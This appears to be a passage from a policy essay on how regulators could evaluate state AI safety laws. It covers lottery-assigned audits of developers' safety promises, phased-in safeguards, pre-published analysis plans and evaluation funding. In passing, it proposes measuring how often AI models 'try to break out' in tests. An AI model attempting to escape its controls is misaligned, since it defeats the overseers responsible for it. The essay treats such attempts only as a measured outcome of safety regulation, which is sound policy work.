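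A developer's staff might also neglect promises that the lottery did not select for audit. If auditing raises fulfilment from 70% to 80% among audited promises while it falls to 65% among the rest, the study will show a benefit of 15 percentage points, although overall fulfilment has risen by only 2.5. To detect this, the regulator could audit a quarter of the promises in some periods and three-quarters in others, choosing the periods by lottery. If fulfilment of unaudited promises is lower in the periods with more auditing, staff are probably shifting effort from unaudited promises to audited ones.

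The final check could itself hide the effect of audits. If developers expect a penalty for anything the assessor finds, they will treat every promise as audited, and the two groups will look alike. The law would have to stop regulators from punishing developers for what the assessor finds about unaudited promises, except where there is imminent danger. Legislators may not like this restriction, but without it they might conclude that audits achieve nothing when the threat of the final check had in fact improved both groups.

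Developers could also improve their scores by promising less. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their plans within 30 days, so an evaluator can see many of the promises they have dropped. The evaluator should finalize the list of promises before each lottery and report the results twice, once leaving out promises the developer later withdrew and once counting them as broken.

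Illinois would need to amend its law to allow a lottery study. The developer currently chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. For the study, the regulator would have to run the lottery. The auditor currently reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations, but the study would need a score for each promise. The state could keep the yearly audit of every developer and use the lottery to decide which promises get a much deeper examination.

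This study would measure compliance with safety plans, not the risk of catastrophe. It would count a late report the same as a failure to test a dangerous model, and a developer could keep every promise in a plan that omits the worst danger. It also couldn't show how developers would behave without the law, because the law covers every promise in both groups. California's random workplace inspections had the same limitation.

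### Should some developers get more time?

Phasing in a duty creates a temporary comparison group. A regulator could use a lottery to decide which of a developer's new models must have an extra safeguard this year and which must have it next year. It could then compare how often the two groups try to break out in the same tests. But if the developer applied what it learned to all its models, the comparison would understate the benefit.

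One objection is that some models would go without the safeguard in the meantime. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017) raises this problem and adds that unequal rules can distort competition, courts may consider them arbitrary, and companies that know they are in an experiment may change their behaviour to influence the result. The Conference recommends randomised trials only where they are appropriate.

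Greenstone replies that nobody knows whether most rules work until someone tests them, and that a lottery is the fairest way to choose when the government can't afford to cover everyone at once. The argument for a lottery could apply to AI audits if there are too few qualified auditors at first, but it is less convincing for a cheap safeguard that every developer could adopt immediately.

The risk added by delaying a safeguard depends on how much risk the safeguard removes. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and an extra safeguard would reduce it by a tenth. Delaying the safeguard for six months on models responsible for half the risk would add a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe. If the annual risk were 1 in 100 and the safeguard would halve it, the same delay would add a 1 in 800 chance, which would be very hard to justify for a study.

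Nobody knows the real probabilities, so legislators should apply the basic duties to everyone from the start and phase in only additions whose value is in doubt. Reporting duties should come first in any case, because they provide the baseline without delaying any safeguard.

### Getting an answer before the law changes

A regulator should publish the main outcome it will measure and its method of analysis before it sees any results. If it tests 20 unrelated outcomes of a law that does nothing, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one that is statistically significant at the 5% level. Without a published analysis plan, supporters and opponents can each pick the result that suits them. The analysis plan takes little effort to write, and the regulator can still amend it when the technology changes, as long as it dates each amendment and makes it before looking at the new data.

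Publishing the evaluation plan also tells developers which results they need to look good on. The regulator can reduce this problem by announcing what it will measure, such as attempted break-ins, while having an independent body keep the exact test scenarios secret. It can't hide everything, so it should also look at outcomes that carry no reward or penalty for developers.

Evaluation also needs funding, and SB 53 provides none. Peacock and colleagues point out that in 1978 Congress let the Department of Agriculture spend up to 0.5% of the funds for one food programme on evaluating it. They want Congress to write evaluation duties into law, because agencies often ignore presidential instructions to review their rules. An AI regulator busy with incidents and lawsuits could ignore such instructions too.

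The law may change before even a funded study is finished. California reviews its definitions every year, and from 2029 Illinois officials must suggest any necessary amendments in their annual reports. If legislators change the law every year, researchers may never have two comparable years to study. Legislators could limit routine changes to fixed dates, perhaps every two years, but still act at once in an emergency. The SEC did something similar when it extended its short-selling pilot by more than a year to keep the exemptions in place while it considered the results. When legislators do change what is measured, they could continue the old measurements alongside the new ones.

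Greenstone would go further and have every rule lapse unless a review board assesses it by a set date. A deadline would force somebody to evaluate the rule. But he would also let the board repeal rules that fail a cost-benefit test, and nobody can measure the main benefit of a law against catastrophes, so an AI safety law that halved the risk could easily fail. A better law would set deadlines for questions that researchers can answer, such as whether audits make developers keep more of their promises, and would require legislators to vote on changing the audit rules once they have the results.
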